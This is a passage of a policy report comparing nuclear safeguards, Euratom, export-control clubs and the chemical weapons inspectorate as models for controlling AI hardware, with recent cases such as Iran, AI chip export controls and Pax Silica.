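The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 activities in the field. Of these states, 182 had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The Agency draws its strongest conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, only where both agreements are in force and it has finished a long evaluation. In 2025 it drew that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union.

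The IAEA's work costs little. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Of this, €171.4 million is for verification, or about €900,000 for each state under safeguards. The Agency employs around 2,500 people, of whom only a few hundred are inspectors. Its 180 member states control it partly through its income. For 2026 and 2027 they rejected an increase in line with inflation, which left the budget 3.8 per cent a year below the original proposal while the amount of material under safeguards kept growing. Some states also pay late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total due.

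### The weapon states and North Korea

The five recognised weapon states have given up very little to the Agency. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* (1977), Japan and the European Community's non-weapon states opposed a text in the 1967 NPT negotiations that required inspection only of countries without the bomb. They also objected on commercial grounds, because their nuclear companies would have to open their plants while American competitors would not. In response, the United States offered to put its civilian plants under safeguards, except those with direct significance for national security.

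All five weapon states eventually concluded voluntary agreements of this kind. In 2024 the Agency applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The agreements also allow the governments to withdraw material from safeguards. These inspections can reassure competitors that the weapon states share a little of the burden, but they do not limit the arsenals because they do not cover the weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of particular plants and materials.

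North Korea shows what can happen when the Agency does detect a false declaration. It joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors begin work only in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, and only about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of the Agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

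The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under Agency monitoring. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown but had to leave in April 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists staying ready to return "if and when requested" among the Agency's tasks. The accounting had worked well, exposing the false declaration more than a decade before the first test, but the governments that were warned could not agree on how to stop the programme.

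### Iran since the 2025 attacks

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 agreement with six powers suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment and exceptionally close monitoring. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran cut back the inspectors' access.

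Meanwhile, an older dispute over undeclared sites had continued. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi assessed that three such sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had given no credible explanation for the traces there. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

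American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation within days under a new law, citing the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. A second war halted all field work in February 2026. A memorandum between the United States and Iran in June led Grossi to expect inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran says American attacks resumed three weeks after the signing.

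The main worry is Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which inspectors last verified before the June 2025 attacks. At that level it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. This agrees with Grossi's warning, in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to. The Agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by June 2026 the IAEA (2026) had lost continuity of knowledge over this stock.

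On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure and have said the referral has no legal basis. The Agency followed much the same procedure in 2006, but the permanent members were willing to act together then.

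The two sides also disagree about what the Board must prove. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a statement on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, stresses that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, and that the Statute requires a report after a finding of non-compliance. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) maintains that such a finding needs credible evidence of a breach, and that the Agency has never reported the diversion of even a gram. The standard safeguards agreement supports the Western reading because it allows the Board to report a state when the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. Without this rule, a government could escape a finding by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

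Najafi's other argument is stronger. He said that war had made safe access "materially impossible", that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation in such circumstances, and that the Agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. This is a reasonable defence while bombs are falling, but it does not explain why Iran has withheld written information about its uranium or the location of the Isfahan plant. Grossi has also said repeatedly that no technical obstacle prevents visits to the damaged sites. Iranian officials have given political reasons too. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said on 29 November that the Agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*).

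The attacks may also have made inspection riskier for other countries. In 1946, Stalin's government feared that a survey of its nuclear sites would also serve as a list of targets. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence on Iran and did not need the Agency's files to find the main plants, but years under safeguards did not protect those plants from attack. A government deciding whether to declare a new facility now has to consider that.

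In mid-November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the Agency's only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

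## Euratom: a European body with legal control over nuclear fuel

On 25 March 1957, Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a treaty that gave the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) legal title to their civilian plutonium and enriched uranium. Euratom also got the sole right to sign contracts for nuclear fuel, and it could inspect private plants and punish the companies that ran them. The IAEA, which opened the same year, could only store and sell what governments chose to donate. Euratom is the largest transfer of control on paper among the nine cases, but fuel buyers were negotiating for themselves again from 1960, and by 1965 France had stopped applying the supply rules.

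### What the treaty transferred

The treaty set up a Supply Agency to handle the trade in nuclear materials. The Commission, Euratom's executive, supervises the Agency, appoints its head and can veto its decisions. Under *Chapter 6 Supplies* of the treaty, the Agency has a right of option, or first refusal, on all uranium, thorium and plutonium produced in the member states. Producers must offer their material to the Agency before they use, store or transfer it. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, including those for imports. For example, a Belgian power company cannot legally buy Canadian uranium from the mine without the Agency.

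Users tell the Agency what they need, and producers tell it what they can sell. The Agency announces the offers and collects orders by a deadline. If orders exceed the supply, it divides the supply in proportion to the size of each order. For example, if a producer offered 100 tonnes and two companies ordered 80 and 120, they would get 40 and 60, whichever countries they came from.

The Agency has much less discretion than a government issuing export licences. It must fill every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it, and it may not favour one lawful use over another. The six governments centralised the buying mainly so that none of them could secure a privileged supply. If the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission must let users buy directly from abroad for a year at a time.

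Community ownership is also weaker than the term suggests. It covers "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, even when a private company has made or imported them. But the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the holder an unlimited right to use and consume the material, provided it obeys the rules on supply, safety and inspection. The holder also gains or loses from any change in the material's value. A power company can therefore burn the Community's uranium in its own reactor and keep the profits. By contrast, the authority that the American consultants proposed in 1946 would have run the dangerous plants itself.

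The inspectors have more real power. They have access at all times to any place, data or person necessary to verify that nobody has diverted material from its declared use. If a plant's operator turns them away, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for a compulsory order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. By contrast, when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the IAEA could only report the refusal.

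The Commission can also punish companies that break the inspection rules. It can warn them, withdraw financial or technical help, put them under outside management for up to four months, or take away their nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders otherwise.

### Why six governments agreed

West Germany had joined NATO in 1955 and was rearming, only ten years after the war. It had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but its industry would soon be building reactors, and its neighbours wanted to know what happened to the plutonium those reactors produced. Rules that applied to every member state let them monitor West Germany without singling it out, which made the arrangement acceptable to the West German government.

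The six had a model in the European Coal and Steel Community. Its executive, the High Authority, had begun work in 1952, overseen by a council of ministers, an assembly and a court. It could make decisions that bound companies directly, which made it a supranational body, unlike the IAEA, whose members had to carry out its decisions themselves. After the French parliament rejected a common European army in 1954, supporters of integration looked for fields where they would meet less resistance, such as atomic energy, which had few established companies to object.

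Governments also expected fuel to be scarce. The European Office of Cyprus' *60 years of European nuclear research* cites dwindling coal reserves and the Suez crisis of 1956, which had interrupted oil deliveries from the Middle East. Nuclear power promised an alternative, but only for countries that could get uranium, and a common buyer offered some protection to those without mines.

The United States supported the project, partly to strengthen Western Europe and partly to sell reactors there. In August 1958 both houses of Congress passed a law on cooperation with Euratom within a week of its introduction. An agreement that November allowed the Community to obtain American enriched uranium through the Supply Agency.

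Other European institutions made the bargain easier. The six countries signed the Euratom and common market treaties on the same day, so France, which cared more about Euratom, and West Germany, which cared more about trade, could each accept the treaty it wanted less in order to get the other. A shared court would hear disputes under both treaties, so smaller countries could expect the rules to bind France and West Germany as well.

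### How governments and buyers got their freedom back

France had kept the right to build a bomb. The treaty exempts material from inspection while a state is specially processing it for defence, and afterwards if the state keeps it in a military establishment. The Community owns only material that is subject to inspection, so it does not own the exempt material. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, less than four months before the Supply Agency began work.

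By then unsold coal was piling up in the Coal and Steel Community, especially in Belgium. In 1959 the High Authority asked to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it impose production and import quotas. It needed the ministers' consent, and on 14 May they refused. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour and France, West Germany and Italy voted against, according to CVCE (1997), an archive of European integration.

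Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* describes what each government was protecting. Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, preferred tariffs on outside coal to production quotas. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. France hinted that it might disobey an order to cut output, since the cut would help Belgium by shifting unemployment to France. The French minister, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, denied that the governments were taking powers back and said they had only refused permission to exercise new ones. He was legally right, because the treaty had always required their consent. But their refusal meant that the High Authority could not impose quotas in the kind of emergency the treaty meant them for.

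Euratom's supply rules weakened more quietly. The expected shortage never came, and uranium became plentiful. In May 1960 the Agency adopted a simplified procedure for natural uranium and thorium, under which users chose their supplier, negotiated the terms and sent the contract to the Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days, it legally counted as having concluded the contract. The US Atomic Energy Commission was almost the only seller of enriched uranium, and it wanted to know the user and the intended use before each sale. The Agency took part in these deals, but the American government still decided who could buy.

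Under the treaty, the Council of Ministers could confirm the supply rules after seven years, at the end of 1964, or else adopt new ones. Confirmation needed only a simple majority, so the other five member states could have outvoted France. The Commission instead proposed amendments, which required unanimity, and the Council adopted none. France then declared that the whole supply chapter had lapsed.

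The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) describes how the French Atomic Energy Commission imported 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from Germany, 116 kilograms of plutonium from Italy and more plutonium from Canada, all without telling the Agency. The European Commission discovered most of these deals only in 1968, and took France to court in March 1971.

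France's best argument was that the Commission itself had abandoned the rules. The drafters had planned for scarcity, but buyers now made their own deals. France claimed that the Agency had never used even its remaining power to reject contracts. France also resented that the system gave European producers no preference over foreign ones. It had built its own enrichment plant to avoid depending on the Americans, and in 1959 the Commission had turned down France's offer of enriched uranium because of the price. The Commission replied that the Agency still checked contracts and that a common buyer had got Europe good terms from the United States.

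The Court ruled against France on all the contracts, though it dismissed a lesser complaint about missing annual reports. It held that states had transferred real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only if the treaty expressly said so. The supply rules therefore remained provisionally in force until the Council replaced them. A rule also stayed binding even if market conditions had made it less necessary.

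This was a strong statement of supranational law, but its practical effect was modest. The Court could declare a breach but could not fine France, and the ruling did not bring back central buying. The governments have never agreed on a replacement, so the chapter that the Court called temporary in 1971 is still in the treaty. It still mattered in 1994, when the Agency let a German power company, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, buy uranium only on condition that none of it came from the former Soviet republics. The company sued, but lost in 1997 and again on appeal in 1999. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Legal basis* lists both judgments.

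### The Supply Agency and Russian fuel

The Agency has 17 staff in Luxembourg, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*. They processed 259 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2024 and 266 in 2025, about one each working day. The Agency also publishes prices, monitors stocks and oversees the supply of medical isotopes. New rules replaced the 1960 procedure in 2021, but the Agency still signs supply contracts, so it can ask for changes.

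The Euratom Supply Agency has used its power over fuel contracts more since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a growing number of negotiations over specific contract terms where the origin of the fuel looked risky. The Agency also advises companies to build up stocks and avoid relying on a single supplier. Dependence is deepest at Russian-designed VVER reactors, which long had only one source of fuel. By the end of 2025, every EU operator of a VVER had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

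Deliveries have been slower to change. Russia's share of the EU's natural uranium fell from 23 per cent in 2023 to 16 per cent in 2024, according to a blog post by vaee, *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*. But in 2025, Russian deliveries rose at all three stages that the Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory* tracks by origin.

| Russian deliveries to EU power companies | 2024 | 2025 |
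|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 2,185 tonnes (15.6%) | 2,346 tonnes (16.0%) |
| Conversion into gas for enrichment | 2,977 tonnes (22.4%) | 3,233 tonnes (24.4%) |
| Enrichment, in thousands of separative work units | 2,450 (23.5%) | 2,735 (22.5%) |

Part of the increase may be stockpiling, since companies have been buying more than they load into reactors. By the end of 2025 they held enough uranium for more than three reloads on average. European enrichment plants supplied a third more than the year before, so Russia's share of enrichment fell even though its deliveries grew.

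The Agency can make Russian fuel harder to buy, but European governments have not banned it. In May 2025 the Commission published a plan to phase it out, partly by restricting new contracts that need the Agency's signature. *Ending European Union imports of Russian uranium*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the EU may need a clearer, phased strategy. The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported that the Commission was still preparing restrictions and had set no date for them.

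Inspection has worked better than central buying. In 2024 Euratom's safeguards covered 99.94 per cent of the more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material in the EU, and the inspectors found no diversion. They make many visits jointly with the IAEA.

### Does this kind of control need a political union?

Euratom's history suggests that states may accept supranational control only inside a close political union. Britain left Euratom along with the EU in January 2020, although much of its nuclear industry wanted to stay, because the government did not want to remain under the European Court of Justice. It kept international inspection through a new agreement with the IAEA.

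But the six were not a close political union in 1957. Four of them had been under German occupation little more than a decade earlier, and France had just rejected a common army. Much of the union came later, partly through the institutions they were creating. Closer ties also did not stop three governments from blocking the High Authority in 1959, or France from ignoring the supply rules after 1964. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that a shared court and the chance to trade concessions across many subjects make such control easier to accept and harder to abandon. The EU has since used the same institutions to regulate AI developers.

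What each country stood to lose explains at least as much. Most of the six were buyers with little nuclear industry of their own, so they had little independence to give up. France, which had the most advanced programme, insisted on the defence exemption and later stopped following the supply rules. The United States, which had almost all the enriched uranium for sale, stayed outside Euratom and kept control of its exports. Countries without frontier AI could similarly set up a joint buyer of hosted access, with or without a political union, but it could distribute only the access that the American or Chinese government allowed companies to sell.

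## Export control clubs: CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Euratom brought together countries that mostly bought nuclear fuel, but countries that sell sensitive technology have formed clubs too. Members agree on what to withhold and from whom, while each government still decides on its own export licences. The United States and its allies formed the first club, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949 to restrict exports to communist states. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Governments have since used similar methods to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

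### How CoCom worked

CoCom's founders agreed on its framework in November 1949 without signing a treaty, and it began work in Paris in January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for the US Congress, says they probably never put their understanding in writing. Secrecy helped some governments take part, because an open embargo might have met resistance at home. Membership eventually reached 17, covering most of NATO as well as Japan and Australia, according to The IT Law Wiki.

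CoCom's members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which included computers, jet engines and machine tools. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 170 by August 1954.

A company could ask for an exception. Suppose a French firm wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet ministry. It would apply to the French government, which would take the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to consent, so the United States, like any other member, could stop the sale by itself. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31, but the United States had objected to 30 of those. Another 176 were still pending, and most delays began in Washington. The figures leave out any sales that companies never proposed because they expected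 a refusal.

CoCom came close to pooling its members' control over exports, since one member's objection could hold back a government that wanted to sell. But its decisions had no legal force. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway, as members did about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, members did not submit awkward cases to the committee, as when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

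American aid helped keep CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only about $1.8 billion. Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though no president ever did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States could still restrict some of its allies' exports, because foreign companies needed an American licence to resell American goods or technology.

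The allies also found CoCom useful. West German officials thought it necessary, and Japan could cite the list when refusing Chinese or Soviet requests for goods it preferred not to sell. French officials suspected that commercial rivalry motivated many objections. One of them summed up a competitor's attitude as "I shall prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too."

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its CoCom partners to stop granting exceptions to the export controls, according to the National Academies. The change did not address companies that lied to their own governments.

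### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. Under an April 1981 deal, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track.

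King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how both companies lied to get export licences. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian facility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for less capable equipment. Neither government discovered the truth in time, and CoCom had no inspectors to send to Leningrad. Four more machines, disguised as drilling machines, followed under a second deal in 1983.

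An employee of a small Japanese trading company involved in the sale contacted CoCom, which may be how the secret came out. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an essay by an unnamed CIA officer, describes how the United States then struggled to get Japan to act. The Japanese government denied the allegations in 1986 and that December, relying on information from Toshiba, rejected fuller American evidence. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan admitted a violation only between May and July, after the American press had reported the story.

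CoCom could not punish anyone, so the companies' own governments did. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. A court also convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

Many in Congress wanted much more. On 1 July 1987, nine members smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, the opening scene of Almendron's *The Return of Export Controls*. Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington to argue against a proposed import ban of two to five years, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The Reagan administration also opposed sanctions because it preferred to work with its allies to improve CoCom.

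Congress passed a milder version in August 1988. The resulting order, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Federal agencies also had to stop buying from those two firms and their parent companies, with some exceptions, but Toshiba itself could still sell televisions to American consumers.

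Japan and Norway tightened their controls and raised their penalties, according to a US government paper in the CIA's archive. The United States brought this about mostly through diplomacy and the threat of closing its market, neither of which depended on CoCom's rules. The harm done by the sale is less clear. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials disagreed on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived.

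### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nuclear exporters began meeting in London the next year to agree on stricter conditions, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of those meetings. It now has 48 members, including Russia and China. The group has no treaty. Its members adopt guidelines by consensus, and each government then decides on its own exports.

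Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required buyers other than the five recognised weapon states to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. India, which had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT, would not accept this requirement, so when the United States promised it civilian nuclear cooperation in 2005, the United States needed the group to grant an exemption. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards.

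Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that held out for tougher terms, such as an end to trade if India tested another bomb. The United States lobbied them heavily, and India repeated its voluntary promise not to test. On 6 September 2008 the group approved the exemption without an automatic cut-off. Ireland formally had the same veto as the United States, but a small country could not easily use it alone to block an ally's main diplomatic project.

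When India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China insisted that members must belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India stayed out. China also built two more reactors for Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, on the grounds that it had agreed to supply them before joining the group in 2004. Other governments disputed this reading of the rules but could not stop the sale.

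### Wassenaar and national discretion

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later, with Russia among the founding members, and dropped CoCom's rule that members could veto one another's sales. Under its *Initial Elements* (1996), as amended through 2002, each state has "sole responsibility" for allowing or refusing an export and acts on the basis of "national discretion".

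Suppose Britain refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a company in a non-member country. It should tell the other members within 60 days. Italy may still sell the company an essentially identical laser a month later, as long as it tells the others within 60 days of approving the licence. Members can therefore find out that Italy has undercut Britain, but perhaps only after the laser has left the country.

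Wassenaar's members still draw up the control lists together, and any change requires consensus, so a Russian objection can keep a new type of computer off the list. In CoCom, by contrast, the unanimity rule allowed the United States to block the export of a listed computer to the Soviet Union.

| Group | Decision that needs every member's consent | What a single objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Selling an embargoed item to a communist country | Block another member's sale |
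| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exempting a country from the supply conditions | Keep the conditions in place for that country |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Adding an item to the control lists | Keep the item off the lists, but not block a sale |

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have adopted few significant new controls, and Western governments blame Russia. Outsiders cannot easily check which members blocked which proposals, because the discussions are confidential.

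### Chip controls outside Wassenaar

On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced the first broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. The rules also covered the equipment for making these chips and limited how Americans could help Chinese factories produce them. They even applied to some chips that foreign companies made with American technology, much as the re-export rules had extended American control over French products in CoCom's day.

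The United States imposed its controls on its own, but it needed other countries' help to control all the equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. If these companies had kept selling to China, it would still have had access to much of the equipment it needed, and American toolmakers would have lost customers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

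In July 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's lithography machines. Neither government named China in its rules. In October the United States extended its controls to certain older ASML machines. A year later the Netherlands began licensing those machines itself, so ASML again applied to the Dutch government, rather than the US government, for permission to export them.

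Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, made a complaint much like the French ones about CoCom. He said the lithography ban benefited American toolmakers because China would have to buy more etching and deposition machines, which mainly came from the United States. The video essay *Toshiba's Big Technology Export Scandal* quotes his remarks.

Governments then began to coordinate other controls without Russia's consent. From 2023, several Wassenaar members, including Japan, Britain and France, adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. The United States did the same in September 2024 and waived the individual licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent rules. The waiver gave other governments a reason to adopt the controls, and no Wassenaar member could veto them because each country set its own.

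Other countries also had no veto when the United States relaxed its controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Under a rule like CoCom's, these sales would have needed the consent of the Netherlands and Japan, which had given up some of their own companies' sales at American request.

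### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has since tried to build a wider group. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. On 15 November 2026, some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Financial Times reported an agreement among nine governments, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), but the State Department lists ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

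The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed on a common framework for identifying technologies whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also want to protect the ports, energy networks and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of national policies. So each member would still apply its own laws, as in the older clubs.

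The declaration does not name China or specify how members will carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A separate American project may prove more concrete. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo and flag risky shipments, beginning in Panama. It might help against chip smuggling, which CoCom's methods would have left to each country's customs service. National authorities would still decide whether to let a shipment through.

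The Netherlands, an important supplier whose government licenses exports of ASML's machines, was not among the first signatories of Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the country to join within a week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

### Who benefits from a club

A club of this kind is the easiest international arrangement to set up for AI hardware. It needs only the few countries that make the essential chips and machines, and they can start without a treaty or China's agreement. They also give up little, since each can still grant or refuse a licence. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the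 best placed initiative of its kind.

The case for an export control club is weaker for the models themselves, because a club of American allies cannot withhold Chinese open models. It could restrict the chips that others need to train or run such models at scale. That would slow them down but would not control who may use the models.

Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and objects to a few countries setting the terms for everyone. American officials have answered such criticism by saying, in a statement carried by LatestLY, that Pax Silica "is not about isolating others". But the aims of American policy described at a Hudson Institute event with Helberg included making "American-led systems" the global default. That aim is commercial as well as security-related,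 and buyers have good reason to notice this.

These clubs do not serve all suppliers. ASML, for example, lost sales. The United States had the most influence, but its own companies could also lose business because of its strictness. After President Carter refused Sperry-Univac a licence in 1978 to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, the contract went to a French firm, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Excluded countries also differ in their ability to respond. In 2023, China responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Kenya has no comparable leverage, and the list of Pax Silica members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) included no African country.

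The Nuclear Suppliers Group let outside countries become eligible to buy from its members by putting all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, though no member had to sell to them. IAEA inspectors judged whether they complied. The State Department's account of the San Francisco Declaration contains no similar offer. A supplier club for AI could make one by tying access to chips to published security standards and independent checks, but its members would then have to accept that a country they distrusted might qualify.

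## The chemical weapons inspectorate and its access to private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 restricts trade much as a supplier club does, but any country can join it, and members must let international inspectors into their private chemical plants. The treaty bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they have. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it makes no exception for the great powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. But no government has used the treaty's strongest tool, the right to demand a short-notice inspection of another member, and an American law lets the president refuse such an inspection.

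### Declarations and routine visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. They meet in a Conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 states. The inspectors work for a secretariat under a director-general. Governments declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian sites that handle certain chemicals. At weapons sites, inspectors check the stocks and watch their destruction.

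How closely the OPCW inspects a civilian plant depends on what the plant makes. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals.

| Category | Examples | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | Regular checks at the few sites that may make them; no country may hold more than a tonne |
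| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |
| Other organic chemicals, above a set tonnage | Many ordinary products | As for Schedule 3 |

Guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes a typical visit. The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant, its safety measures and its confidentiality rules. The inspectors can then walk around the site, ask questions and read records to check whether the government's declaration was accurate.

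The OPCW can make such visits to about 5,000 industrial sites, and before the pandemic it made 241 a year. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every twenty years, although they visit plants with Schedule 2 chemicals more often. A careful cheat could also work at a site the government had never declared. The treaty's drafters added challenge inspections for such cases.

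### A challenge inspection, step by step

If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of making nerve agent in a pesticide factory, Article IX lets it demand an inspection of any place on the other's territory (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither of the two governments may take part in the vote.

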